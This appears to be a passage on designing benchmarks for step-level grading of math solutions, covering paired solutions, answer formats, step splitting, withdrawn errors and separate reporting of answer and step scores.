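Both solutions in a pair should reach the right answer, so that a judge can't choose between them by solving the problem. They should also have similar length and wording. In MPBench, the reference solution probably stood out by its style, which may have helped weak judges identify it. Suitable flawed solutions are hard to produce. When GPT-4 planted errors for Modified TheoremQA, only four of the 95 altered solutions still reached the right answer. Builders can invent errors that cancel, as in solution E, but these may look artificial. They can instead collect natural cases, but people must then read many solutions that reach the right answer.

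Answers should be hard to guess if the same items will also test solvers. A number such as 109 is much harder to guess than one of four options. Open answers are harder to grade, because different wording can express the same answer. See2Think uses a judge model to grade them. It keeps the answer choices in 127 problems where the choices are part of the problem.

Each step should make one claim that an annotator can check. If a line combined the count of the bags with the multiplication, a single label couldn't show which part was wrong. The number of lines also affects the mean score. Adding six true but unnecessary lines to solution E would raise its mean from 0.50 to 0.80 without correcting anything. Splitting solutions into uniform steps makes them easier to label but less like the text that models normally write.

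Annotators need a rule for errors that a solution later corrects. For example, a model might write "There are 13 bags", count again and continue with 14. One workable rule is to mark the first count as wrong and withdrawn, then judge the later lines by what they use. Researchers could then report results with and without withdrawn errors. The rule requires an extra label, and annotators will sometimes disagree about whether a later line still depends on the mistake. PRMBench's cosine example would be such a case, because the solution abandons its detour but never justifies the answer.

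Finally, benchmarks should report answer scores separately from step scores, and the rate of accepting correct steps separately from the rate of catching wrong ones. The model trained only on node coverage had the best coverage and the worst accuracy, and a single combined score would have hidden one of those facts. Separate scores won't always identify a single best model, so developers would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for sounder reasoning.
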